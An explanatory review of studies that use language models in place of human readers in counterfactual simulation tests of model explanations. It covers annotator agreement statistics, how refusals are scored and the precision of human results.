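# Language models as substitutes for human readers in tests of model explanations

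## What does a simulator do, and why use a model instead of a person?

Counterfactual simulation tests the explanations that language models give for their answers. A reader sees a question, a model's answer and the model's explanation, then predicts how the same model will answer a related question. If the explanation reflects how the model arrives at its answers, the prediction should usually be correct. The test was designed for human readers, but most recent studies use a second language model instead because people are slow and expensive. However, it is far from clear that a model understands an explanation the way a person would.

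The *explained model* is the model whose answers and explanations are being tested; papers also call it the reference model or task model. The *simulator* is the reader who predicts its answers, and a *model simulator* is a language model that does this in place of a person. A *counterfactual* is a changed or related question for which the simulator has to predict the explained model's answer.

The idea goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which described two such tasks for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to reproduce the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person gets an input, an output and an explanation, and has to say what must change to produce a different output. Today's test is still called counterfactual simulation, but it no longer uses that task.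 Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, edited the inputs and had people predict the outputs, which scales better than asking people to invent the edits. Their models classified film reviews and census records, and their explanations included weighted lists of important words. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, extended the test to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose.

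### One round of the test

Chen and colleagues open with an example in which a user asks GPT-4, "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answers yes, explaining that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. The researchers then ask a counterfactual question, whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A reader who understood the explanation would expect another yes, since pork belly is also pork, but GPT-4 answers no.

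This can happen even when everything in the explanation is true. The reader learns something about Morocco but gets a wrong picture of GPT-4. A false explanation can also pass the test, as when a model explains that "all birds can fly" and then answers that penguins can fly. When Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations for plausibility, the ratings had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well the explanations let readers predict the model's answers.

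The test needs a new question because the explanation tends to give away the answer to the old one, so a reader who predicts that answer may just be copying it. This problem is called label leakage. Peter Hase and three co-authors estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

Many explanations have no bearing on the new question. If a model explains that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar, a reader cannot infer its answer about palm trees and should respond "cannot tell". A counterfactual is *simulatable* when the explanation lets the reader infer the model's answer. It is not always clear whether a counterfactual qualifies. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model compares the lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some annotators thought a reader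 could then predict its answer on whether turtles outlive sharks, because the same method applies. Others objected that the explanation doesn't include the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

To reduce such disagreement, Chen and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether the explanation entails an answer, and gave them two rules. Annotators had to accept the explained model's claims even when they were wrong. For example, if the model said an elephant weighs one pound, it would presumably deny that an elephant can defeat a tiger. Where the explanation left a gap, annotators had to fill it with correct facts, looking them up if necessary.

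Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to counterfactuals that require readers to fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. In one example from the 2023 prompts, a model estimates that a pea weighs about one gram, and the counterfactual is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill on a scale. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation does not include. A wrong prediction may then reflect a difference in general knowledge rather than a flaw in the explanation. This also matters when a model replaces the human reader, because the model fills the gap from its own training, which may resemble the explained model's training more closely than any person's knowledge does.

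### Precision and gain

Chen and colleagues score explanations by *simulation precision*, which leaves the "cannot tell" cases out of the count:

simulation precision = correct predictions on simulatable counterfactuals ÷ number of simulatable counterfactuals

Suppose a reader gets ten counterfactuals, cannot tell what the model would answer on four, and predicts five of the other six correctly. Precision is 5/6, or about 83%. If the four abstentions counted as errors, the score would be 50%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4's explanations reached a precision of 81% to 84% with human readers. Chen and colleagues consider this low for a task with only two possible answers.

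Precision has no point of comparison built in. Someone who knows only that GPT-4 thinks a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca, and has read no explanation, might make the same guess about pork belly. *Simulation gain* takes this into account. Here simulation accuracy is the share of all counterfactuals on which the prediction matches the explained model's actual answer:

simulation gain = simulation accuracy with the explanation − simulation accuracy without it

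If a simulator gets 70 of 100 counterfactuals right from the original question and answer alone, and 78 right once it also sees the explanation, the gain is 8 percentage points. (Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement, here 30 points, which gives 27%.)

A gain of 8 points can result from explanations correcting 14 predictions per 100 and spoiling 6. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example of each effect, using questions about Wikipedia passages. In the first, the counterfactual question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted 1890. According to the explained model's reasoning on the original question, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this explanation, the simulator correctly changed its prediction to "no answer". In the second, the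 question was who killed the emperor Tugh Temür. The explanation led the simulator to change its prediction to "no answer", which was wrong because the explained model had named the suspect.

### Why the reader was human

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process by which the model actually reached its answer. Researchers have usually measured this by checking whether another program, of any kind, can learn to predict the model's outputs from its explanations. Chen and colleagues show how permissive this test is with the example of a model's raw weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The weights are a perfectly faithful explanation because they determine the model's behaviour completely and a program that runs them will reproduce every answer, but no person could predict anything from them.

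On this account, simulatability is faithfulness with the reader restricted to human beings. The reader is restricted this way because people have to decide when to trust a model, and an explanation they cannot use does not help them decide. When Chen and colleagues automated the test, they let GPT-4 do the predicting but still judged its work against that of human simulators.

Later papers have loosened the definition. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues for a version in which the predictor may be a human or a language model. Mayne and colleagues require that an explanation help "an observer", and they use five language models as observers in their experiments. They call the property they measure faithfulness. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves, allows the external simulator to be "a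 user or a piece of code". These definitions are coherent, but the example of the weights shows that the score depends on the reader's abilities as well as the explanation's content. A language model's abilities presumably fall somewhere between those of a person and those of a program that can execute the weights, and a definition cannot determine where.

### What a model simulator receives

Hase and Potts (2026) print their full simulator prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, and the same parts appear in prompts across the literature. The simulator receives the original question, the explained model's answer and explanation, and the counterfactual. It must reply with a single letter, because all the questions are multiple choice. The explanation here is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Other studies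 use a *post-hoc explanation*, which the model writes after answering.

Hase and Potts also warn the simulator that the explained model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer "will NOT work", and that the explained model cannot see the original question while it answers the new one. They tell the simulator to start by finding how the two questions differ. For the comparison run, they remove the explanation and change almost nothing else.

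The warning about correct answers addresses a real risk, because a capable model can solve the new question itself and submit its own answer as the prediction. It is doubtful that instructions prevent this. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt that explicitly told the simulator to imitate another model with one that did not, keeping everything else the same, and found that the instruction generally lowered the scores.

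Studies differ on whether the simulator may abstain. Chen and colleagues let GPT-4 reply that it cannot guess. Hase and Bansal made their participants predict every time, because otherwise an explanation that applies to very few cases could score well on those alone. In Hong and Roth's study of StrategyQA, the model simulators could decline, with each refusal counted as an error, while the human participants had to pick yes or no.

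Counting a simulator's refusals to guess as wrong answers can account for most of an explanation's measured benefit. In one of Hong and Roth's comparisons, GPT-3.5 was the simulator and GPT-4's chains of thought were the explanations. Seeing the explanation raised the simulator's accuracy over all items from 36% to 66%, but its accuracy on the items where it guessed rose only from 81% to 85%. Most of the gain came from guessing more often, on 77% of items instead of 44%. This raises accuracy over all items because a blind guess at a yes/no question is right about half the time, while a refusal is always counted as wrong. The human participants could not gain in this way.

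Simulators also differ in whether they reason before predicting. The worked examples in Chen and colleagues' prompt contain a sentence or two of reasoning before each prediction, and GPT-4 reasons in the same way. Hase and Potts have their simulator answer immediately by default, because they found that reasoning first did not make it more accurate and they wanted a simulator fast enough to monitor models in use.

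A test can also include a baseline run in which the simulator does not see the explanation. Chen and colleagues had no such baseline, so their precision scores cannot show how much the explanation contributed to correct predictions. Hase and Bansal had introduced it three years earlier with human participants, and Hong and Roth, Mayne and colleagues, and Hase and Potts all use one.

### Three uses of a model simulator

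Researchers run this procedure for different purposes, and evidence that justifies it for one purpose may be worth little for another.

Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, use a simulator to estimate what people would predict. They compared GPT-4's predictions with those of human annotators and found that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They then used it in place of the annotators on one of their two tasks, choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, did something similar for news summaries and medical advice. There the simulator cannot predict the exact wording, so it checks whether the points that the explanation treats as important appear in the new output. The practice is older than chatbots. *Leakage-Adjusted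 Simulatability* used T5, a small language model by present standards, as a proxy for a human reader, and supported the choice with two experiments with people.

A model simulator that replaces people has to agree with them on the kind of explanation and question being tested. General evidence that models judge as people do is not quite enough. In their study of Wikipedia questions, Hong and Roth justify using GPT-5-mini by citing work in which language models approximate human judgments. Much of that work concerns rating the quality of answers, which is a different task from predicting what another model will answer.

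Other researchers want to know whether an explanation contains any predictive information at all, regardless of who could use it. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 explained models with five simulators and found that explanations improved predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A simulator need not resemble a person for this purpose, and a more capable one is better at detecting predictive information. The claim does require a fair comparison with predictions made without the explanation, and some assurance that the gain comes from what the explanation reveals about the model and not from leaked answers. Even then, the result does not show that the explanation would have helped a person.

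Negative results need similar care. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had it estimate the probability that the edit would change the explained model's behaviour. In some runs the simulator could also consult tools that translate the explained model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and this held for simulators from three model families. That is good evidence that current models cannot get much help from these tools on this task, though a specialist with more time might. The tools may have failed partly because their output described both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never a causal link between them.

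The last use of a simulator is as a training reward. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that if a model can score explanations automatically, the explained model can be trained to raise the score. Hase and Potts have done this by rewarding chains of thought that lead a simulator to correct predictions. The simulator then shapes the explanations as well as measuring them, because training favours whatever helps that particular simulator, including things that no person would notice. Checking before training that the simulator agrees with people therefore gives little evidence about the explanations that training produces. Those explanations have to be tested afterwards on readers that had no part in the reward, and on people if the aim is to help people.

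### What human readers cost

Chen and colleagues generated ten counterfactuals for each StrategyQA explanation and asked three annotators about each one, so a single explanation took thirty judgments, or $18 at 60 cents each. Testing a hundred explanations from each of the four systems they compared would take 12,000 judgments and cost $7,200. Because the task is hard to explain, the annotators also had to pass an eleven-question exam, and the researchers were available to answer their questions.

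Smaller human studies cost less but give less precise results. Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates in person, at $15 an hour, and collected just over 2,100 responses. These were split across five explanation methods and two kinds of data, so each estimated gain had a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, and only one of the ten estimates was statistically significant. Most gains of the size that Mayne and colleagues report would be too small to detect with margins that wide. In Hong and Roth's study of StrategyQA, 28 volunteers worked on 50 questions with seven counterfactuals each. By the paper's counts, they made about 1,400 predictions and gave a confidence rating and a written reason for each. This was still a fraction of what the model simulators covered.

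Mayne and colleagues' experiment would be too large to run with human readers. It has 7,000 pairs of questions, 18 explained models and five simulators, each predicting with and without the explanation, for a total of 1.26 million predictions. Replacing the five simulators with one person would still leave 252,000 predictions, which would cost about $150,000 at Chen and colleagues' rate. Human scoring would also slow down training, because each round has to wait for the scores from the round before. Hase and Potts draw up to 16 chains of thought for each of 1,000 training questions and repeat this for up to six rounds, which can mean 96,000 scores in one run.

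Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted evaluation without human subjects where experiments with people would be unethical or premature. They also acknowledged that such experiments could require more resources than a researcher has, but they thought proxies were most appropriate after human experiments had validated them. Limpijankit and colleagues followed that order. They first had human annotators judge explanations, with three counterfactuals per explanation, and measured how closely GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to annotate a larger evaluation of three language models, with five counterfactuals per explanation.

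## How often do model and human simulators give the same answer?

Two studies have compared model simulators with people judgment by judgment. In both, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and slightly better on one task in each study. These results are the main support for replacing human simulators, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because people agreed only moderately when they had to predict an answer, and all the annotators worked under rules that an ordinary reader of an explanation doesn't have.

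### Agreement on predictions

Chen and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Annotators had to get at least nine of the eleven exam questions right to take part. Three of them judged each counterfactual. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 (called GPT-3 in the results) did the same task. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, between each model and each annotator, and compared each model's average with the average between annotators.

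On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.504 between people, 0.486 between people and GPT-4, and 0.339 between people and GPT-3.5. The other task used the Stanford Human Preference dataset, where the explained model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. Kappa on that task was 0.265 between people, 0.296 between people and GPT-4, and 0.058 between people and GPT-3.5, which is barely better than chance. The 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference paper give the same six numbers. Their captions describe the numbers as agreement with humans divided by the agreement between humans, but this must be a mistake, since the human-human figure would then be 1.

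Chen and colleagues kept human readers for StrategyQA to make sure that their conclusions there held for people. GPT-4 therefore replaced people only on the preference task, where people agreed least with one another. This choice is defensible if they disagreed mostly through carelessness, which a model might avoid. But their disagreement also makes human answers on this task the poorest guide to whether GPT-4 reads an explanation as a person would.

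GPT-4's lead of 0.03 on the preference task is also small and could be due to chance. The paper gives no margin of error for the kappas, but with 1,500 counterfactuals and two equally common answers, a kappa of this size between one pair of annotators would be uncertain by about 0.05 either way. Averaging over several annotators reduces this uncertainty only somewhat.

The conference version also tests whether GPT-4 agrees with people more on the counterfactuals where people agree with each other. Across 1,532 counterfactuals the correlation was 0.398, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that GPT-4 behaves somewhat like a human simulator. However, much of this correlation could arise simply because GPT-4 can match more annotators when they agree. If three annotators split two to one on a yes/no question, GPT-4 can match at most two of them, but it can match all three when they are unanimous.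 If they were unanimous on 60% of the questions, and GPT-4 sided with the majority 85% of the time on both unanimous and split questions, the correlation would still be about 0.37, even though GPT-4 would be no better on the questions that people find clear.

### Working out a kappa

Kappa compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

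kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, each judge the same 100 counterfactuals. They can predict yes, predict no, or decide that they cannot tell. These are invented numbers:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Ben: cannot tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: yes | 25 | 3 | 7 | 35 |
| Ann: no | 3 | 16 | 6 | 25 |
| Ann: cannot tell | 7 | 6 | 27 | 40 |
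| Total | 35 | 25 | 40 | 100 |

The model and human simulators agree on 25 + 16 + 27 = 68 of the 100 counterfactuals, so observed agreement is 0.68. If they had picked labels at random in the same proportions, the probability of agreement would be 0.35 × 0.35 for yes, 0.25 × 0.25 for no, and 0.40 × 0.40 for "cannot tell", or 0.345 in total. Kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345), or 0.51, close to the human figure on StrategyQA.

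Ann and Ben both made a prediction on 47 of the counterfactuals, and they agreed on 41 of these, or 87%. Chance agreement is 52%, so kappa rises to 0.73 when only these are counted. Overall, they disagreed mostly about whether the explanation was enough to make a prediction, and much less often about which answer it implied.

It is unclear which of these calculations Chen and colleagues did, because the paper does not state whether the kappas counted the annotators' third option as a label. On StrategyQA, this option was to mark the explanation as not helpful, and on the preference task it was to answer that the explained model was equally likely to choose either reply. Counting it would make a considerable difference, because annotators judged about 41% of the StrategyQA counterfactuals to be unsimulatable. If the third option counted, a kappa of 0.504 is compatible with people nearly always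 agreeing when they both gave an answer. If it did not, they often predicted opposite answers from the same explanation. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.504 would then correspond to a match on about 75% of counterfactuals, where guessing gives 50%.

The third option was also worded differently for people and GPT-4. On the preference task, the instructions told people to choose it if the explained model could pick either reply, but told GPT-4 to choose it if GPT-4 could not "confidently guess". A reader who leans slightly towards one reply might make a prediction under the first instruction and abstain under the second. Some disagreement between GPT-4 and people may therefore come from the wording rather than from how they understood the explanation.

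The average score can still be useful when agreement on single items is only moderate. To check their method, Chen and colleagues took StrategyQA questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write explanations for the answers it had rejected. Simulation precision fell from 83.4% with normal explanations to 38.2% with these. Human judgments were consistent enough to show a difference that large. Differences of one or two points, such as those the study found between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, are much harder to establish with judgments this noisy.

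### Agreement on a checklist

Limpijankit and colleagues tested news summaries and medical suggestions, with three student annotators for each task. They reported higher agreement than Chen and colleagues, but on an easier question. GPT-4 Turbo first split each explanation into separate points, such as "relevant quotes or statements". The annotators and GPT-4 Turbo then followed similar instructions to mark whether each point was present in the counterfactual input and in the explained model's output.

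Limpijankit and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people as similar overall to people's agreement with each other. For news summaries, the average kappa was 0.61 between GPT-4 Turbo and people and 0.54 between people. For medical suggestions, it was 0.65 between GPT-4 Turbo and people and 0.74 between people.

The news result depends heavily on annotator 2. Annotators 1 and 3 had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, but annotator 2 had only 0.35 with annotator 1 and 0.57 with annotator 3. GPT-4 Turbo's kappas with annotators 1, 2 and 3 were 0.64, 0.48 and 0.71. Without annotator 2, the human-human kappa would be 0.71 and GPT-4 Turbo's average about 0.68, so the model would no longer be ahead. Annotator 3's kappas are also less reliable, because that annotator completed only 73 judgments, compared with 263 and 213 for the other two.

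On the medical task, the three people agreed closely with each other, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.76. GPT-4 Turbo's kappa was 0.74 with one of them and 0.68 with another, but only 0.54 with the third. This third annotator accounts for most of the gap between the model and the people, despite agreeing closely with the other two.

The human-human figures are also based on very little data. Each annotator was assigned seven explanations with three counterfactuals each, but only three of the seven explanations were shared with the others. Agreement between people can be measured only on those three, perhaps a hundred or so judgments per pair, while agreement with the model can be measured on all seven. If the shared explanations were unusually clear or unclear, the comparison would be skewed. Limpijankit and colleagues report that the agreement is statistically significant, which rules out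 chance but does not show that the model is as good as another person.

Low kappas on the news task may also exaggerate the disagreement. The annotators found every listed point in 74 of 76 counterfactual articles, so "present" was the most common label for the inputs. When nearly everything gets the same label, chance agreement is high and a few differences lower kappa sharply. If two annotators each mark 90% of points as present, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 means they agree 88% of the time, compared with 68% for the same kappa on balanced yes/no questions.

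Two annotators can agree perfectly on whether each point in the checklist is present even when the checklist omits or misstates something important. Annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had split the explanation into points correctly in 96% of news cases but only 57% of medical ones. In one medical case it left out the patient's anxiety and stress, and in another it listed possible heat-induced asthma as a symptom, although the explanation offered it as a cause.

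GPT-4 Turbo was also the model being explained in the comparison with people, and it wrote the counterfactuals. Limpijankit and colleagues then used it to judge explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, but did not measure how often it agreed with people on those explanations. Agreement may be just as high, since finding a point in a text should not depend much on who wrote the text.

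### How a model can agree with people better than they agree with each other

A model matches people better than they match each other whenever it makes fewer random errors than they do. In the same way, two imprecise thermometers will each match an accurate one better than they match each other.

This can be put in rough numbers. Suppose that for every counterfactual there is one prediction that the explanation supports. Let *a* be the correlation between a typical person's predictions and these supported predictions, and let *b* be the same for the model. If everyone's errors are independent, two readers can agree beyond chance only because both track the supported prediction. Treating kappa roughly as a correlation gives:

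human-human agreement = a × a

human-model agreement = a × b

On the preference task, a² = 0.265, so *a* is about 0.51. Then ab = 0.296 makes *b* about 0.57. On these assumptions GPT-4 is a slightly more reliable reader than the average annotator, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret the result when they suggest that its annotations are less noisy. The same calculation for all four tasks gives:

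| Task | Human-human kappa | Human-model kappa | Person (*a*) | Model (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Preference | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| News summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

A model could therefore score higher than human-human agreement. A perfect simulator, with *b* equal to 1, would have a kappa of *a* with individual people, or about 0.51 on the preference task. This limit is called a noise ceiling because it comes from noise in the human answers. GPT-4's 0.296 on that task is above the human benchmark but only a little over half the ceiling, so when annotators are noisy, a model can do as well as another annotator and still make many errors. On StrategyQA the ceiling is 0.71, and GPT-4 reached 0.486.

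All of this assumes that simulators make independent errors, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how readers could make the same mistake. The explained model prefers a reply about baking with blueberries because it gives "specific instructions". The counterfactual asks how to print a design on a T-shirt. One reply describes a suitable vinyl and how to apply it, and the other suggests looking for videos on YouTube. Readers would probably guess that the model prefers the detailed reply, even without the explanation. If people and GPT-4 both tend to pick the more detailed reply, they will agree even when the explanation implies that the model would prefer the other one, so their agreement wouldn't show that they understood the explanation in the same way.

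Shared errors can change the conclusion in either direction. If errors common to people and GPT-4 account for 0.10 of the 0.296, *b* falls to 0.38, and GPT-4 is a worse reader than the average person. If people instead share errors with each other that GPT-4 doesn't make, and these account for 0.10 of the 0.265, *a* falls to 0.41 and *b* rises to 0.73, so GPT-4 is a much better reader than the average person. We cannot tell which case holds from the two kappas alone. Checking the predictions against the explained model's actual answers doesn't help either, because a bad explanation can lead a careful reader to the wrong prediction.

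The assumption fails a direct test on the news data. If each annotator has a separate value of *a*, the three human-human kappas are enough to calculate all three values. For annotator 3, a² would be 0.71 × 0.57 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.16, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The cause may be annotator 3's small number of judgments, or errors that annotator 3 shared with the other two. Either way, the news row in the table is only an illustration.

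### What the annotators had to judge

A user who reads an explanation forms some expectation of what the model will do next. Neither study measured this expectation directly.

Chen and colleagues' annotators had to judge what an explanation logically entails. For example, a model's explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks entails that pigs can use them, because pigs are omnivores.

The fact that pigs are omnivores is not in the explanation, so readers must supply it. The explained model might believe that pigs are not omnivores, and it could then answer no without contradicting itself. Chen and colleagues considered having annotators use the model's beliefs but decided that finding these out for every counterfactual would be too slow and difficult. They instead define the ideal simulator as a human who follows the explanation where it applies and uses human knowledge for the rest. A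 model simulator is then accurate to the extent that its answers match that person's.

Untrained readers might predict differently. In an example from the annotators' instructions, a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, and the correct prediction is that it will answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. Many people would predict no, because they would expect a capable chatbot to know that penguins are an exception. That is a reasonable guess about the model, but it doesn't follow from the explanation, so the instructions rule it out. The entry exam probably excluded some people who kept guessing this way. The 0.504 is therefore agreement among people who had learned to read explanations in the same way. People without this training would probably agree less, both with each other and with GPT-4.

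Annotators could also look things up. In one example, a model explains that Olympus Mons, a mountain on Mars, is about 22 kilometres tall and would stick out of the Mariana Trench. To predict the model's answer about the Japan Trench, annotators had to find out that the trench is about 8 kilometres deep. Few users would check this before forming an expectation. GPT-4 had no need to search if it had learned the figure in training. Letting annotators look things up gives them facts that a model simulator often has already, which probably brings human and model answers closer together than they would be in ordinary use.

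GPT-4's StrategyQA prompt contained seven worked examples, including one from the human instructions about whether palm trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar. The prompt did not state the rule about filling gaps with correct facts, but some of the examples applied it. The kappas therefore compare trained people with a model that was prepared in a similar way. This is a fair test of whether GPT-4 can apply the entailment rules, and it applied them about as consistently as the annotators did.

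Limpijankit and colleagues moved further from prediction. They assume that a reader expects every relevant point in the explanation to appear in the new output, and score the output against that assumption. In one example, a model's explanation of its advice to a patient with a persistent runny nose mentions a bacterial culture, a saline nasal rinse, and diagnostic methods such as endoscopy and imaging. When a counterfactual patient describes similar symptoms in different words, the model suggests an antihistamine and a saline rinse. Only one of the three points appears, so the explanation scores 0.33. Nobody asked whether a reader would have expected all three. The annotators saw the output and checked it against a list, so their agreement with GPT-4 Turbo shows that both can tell whether a point appears in a text.

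### Newer simulators

Both studies used simulators from the GPT-4 generation. Limpijankit and colleagues published theirs in October 2025 but chose GPT-4 Turbo because it performed well at low cost. More recent work uses much stronger models. For example, Karvonen and colleagues use five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8.

Comparable kappas between people and these newer simulators are hard to find. Hong and Roth found that explanations made both people and model judges more accurate, but two readers can improve equally and still disagree on many individual questions. Poché and colleagues measured how often recent simulators make the same predictions as each other. This cannot replace a comparison with people, because models trained on similar text may share errors and so agree closely with each other while all differing from human readers.

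Newer models may well agree with people better when applying entailment rules, since GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 and was still below the noise ceiling. This is less certain for prediction in general, because a stronger simulator can respond to an explanation differently from a weaker one. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour, the resulting explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. A kappa measured with GPT-4 does not show which group people are closer to on those explanations.

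## Do explanations help model readers as much as they help people?

A model simulator could agree with people fairly often and still benefit much more from an explanation than they do. In the most direct comparison, Hong and Roth's January 2026 study of StrategyQA, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for one model simulator, 15 points for another and 2 points for people. But much of this gap comes from how the study scored refusals to guess, and the human sample was too small to measure the rest.

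### Seven kinds of counterfactual

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered StrategyQA questions and explained their answers, once with a chain of thought and once with a post-hoc explanation. Two model simulators, the weaker GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, then predicted the explained model's answer to each counterfactual, first without the explanation and then with it.

Hong and Roth suspected that the choice of counterfactuals affects the result, so they used seven sets. The three models being explained each wrote one set, and each of the other four sets applies one type of edit to the original questions. A *presupposition flip* adds a condition meant to reverse the answer. For example, a question about whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley becomes one about Oscars modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight. *Lexical substitution* swaps the key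 term for a synonym or a more general word. *Scalar adjustment* changes a word such as "all" to "some", and *contextualisation* adds one or two relevant facts.

For the weaker simulator, the mean gain was 0.302 with chains of thought and 0.315 with post-hoc explanations. For the stronger one, it was 0.149 and 0.156. The type of explanation made almost no difference, but the gain was about half as large for the stronger simulator, which predicted more answers correctly without an explanation. On contextualised questions, its accuracy without one was 0.627, compared with 0.405 for the weaker simulator.

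The 28 human participants were student volunteers, 18 of whom described themselves as very familiar with language models. They worked on a subset of the questions and saw only GPT-4's explanations. The table compares their results with the simulators' gains on GPT-4's explanations, averaged over the two types of explanation.

| Counterfactual | People, without | People, with | People's gain | Weaker simulator's gain | Stronger simulator's gain |
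|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Presupposition flip | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Contextualisation | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Lexical substitution | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Scalar adjustment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
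| Overall | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

People gained most on contextualised questions, where the stronger simulator gained almost nothing. But each row has only 100 human predictions with the explanation and 100 without, so a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### How much of the gap comes from refusals

The model simulators, unlike the human ones, could refuse to guess, and refusals counted as errors. Part of the models' gain from explanations therefore came from guessing more often. Averaged over the seven kinds of counterfactual, GPT-4's chains of thought raised the stronger simulator's accuracy on all questions from 54% to 70%, and the share of questions on which it guessed from 64% to 81%. When it guessed, it was right 84% of the time without explanations and 86% with them.

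So for every 100 questions, the simulator made 17 more guesses and 16 more correct predictions. The extra guesses were nearly all good, but that doesn't show that the simulator needed the explanation to make them. Had it been forced to guess without one, it would have got some of them right anyway. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have been:

without explanation: 0.540 + 0.5 × 0.359 = 0.720

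with explanation: 0.699 + 0.5 × 0.187 = 0.793

Scoring the questions the simulators declined at 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, reduces the stronger simulator's gain from 0.16 to 0.07 and the weaker simulator's from 0.30 to about 0.13. Both gains would be smaller still if the simulators could answer those questions with better than 50% accuracy. At 60%, for example, the stronger simulator's gain would be under 0.06.

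Some of the published figures are inconsistent, so these corrections are approximate. For instance, when the stronger simulator read GPT-4's post-hoc explanations, it reportedly predicted 56.1% of all lexical substitutions correctly but made a guess on only 52.8% of them. The chain-of-thought figures used here for the stronger simulator agree with each other to within about one percentage point.

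### How precise is the human result?

A gain of 0.02 on 700 predictions is 14 more correct answers. If the predictions with and without explanations were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.614 × 0.386 ÷ 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.03 to 0.07. Explanations may have made people slightly worse at predicting GPT-4, or they may have helped people as much as they helped the stronger simulator after the coin-flip correction. The weaker simulator probably gained more than people did, but that depends on how well it would have guessed on the questions it declined to answer.

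The instructions suggest that participants saw the same questions in both phases. If so, the comparison would be more precise, because only predictions that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right would add to the uncertainty. A gain of 0.02 would still be statistically significant only if fewer than about 7% of the predictions changed this way, and Hong and Roth do not report how many did. The data also come from only 50 original questions and 28 people, so the predictions are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

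The participants' guidelines also contain a mistake. The overview describes the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but it was the reasoning for the original one. In the bowling example, GPT-4's explanation concludes that the answer is no. A participant who believed the overview would take this as GPT-4's answer about the modified Oscars and confidently predict no. The worked examples later in the guidelines use explanations correctly, so the mistake may have misled few people, but it could have lowered participants' accuracy and raised their confidence.

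### Did people and models make the same predictions?

Hong and Roth report that the weaker model simulator matched human predictions 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger simulator matched them an average of 56.6% of the time in both phases.

If people and the simulator each answer yes half the time, 60% agreement gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.2, and 56.6% gives 0.13. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators had a kappa of about 0.49 with GPT-4 on questions from the same dataset. Hong and Roth's participants took no entry exam and could not set aside questions they found unclear, so they probably also agreed with one another less than Chen and colleagues' annotators did. Hong and Roth don't report agreement between participants, so the 60% can't be compared with how often people agreed with each other.

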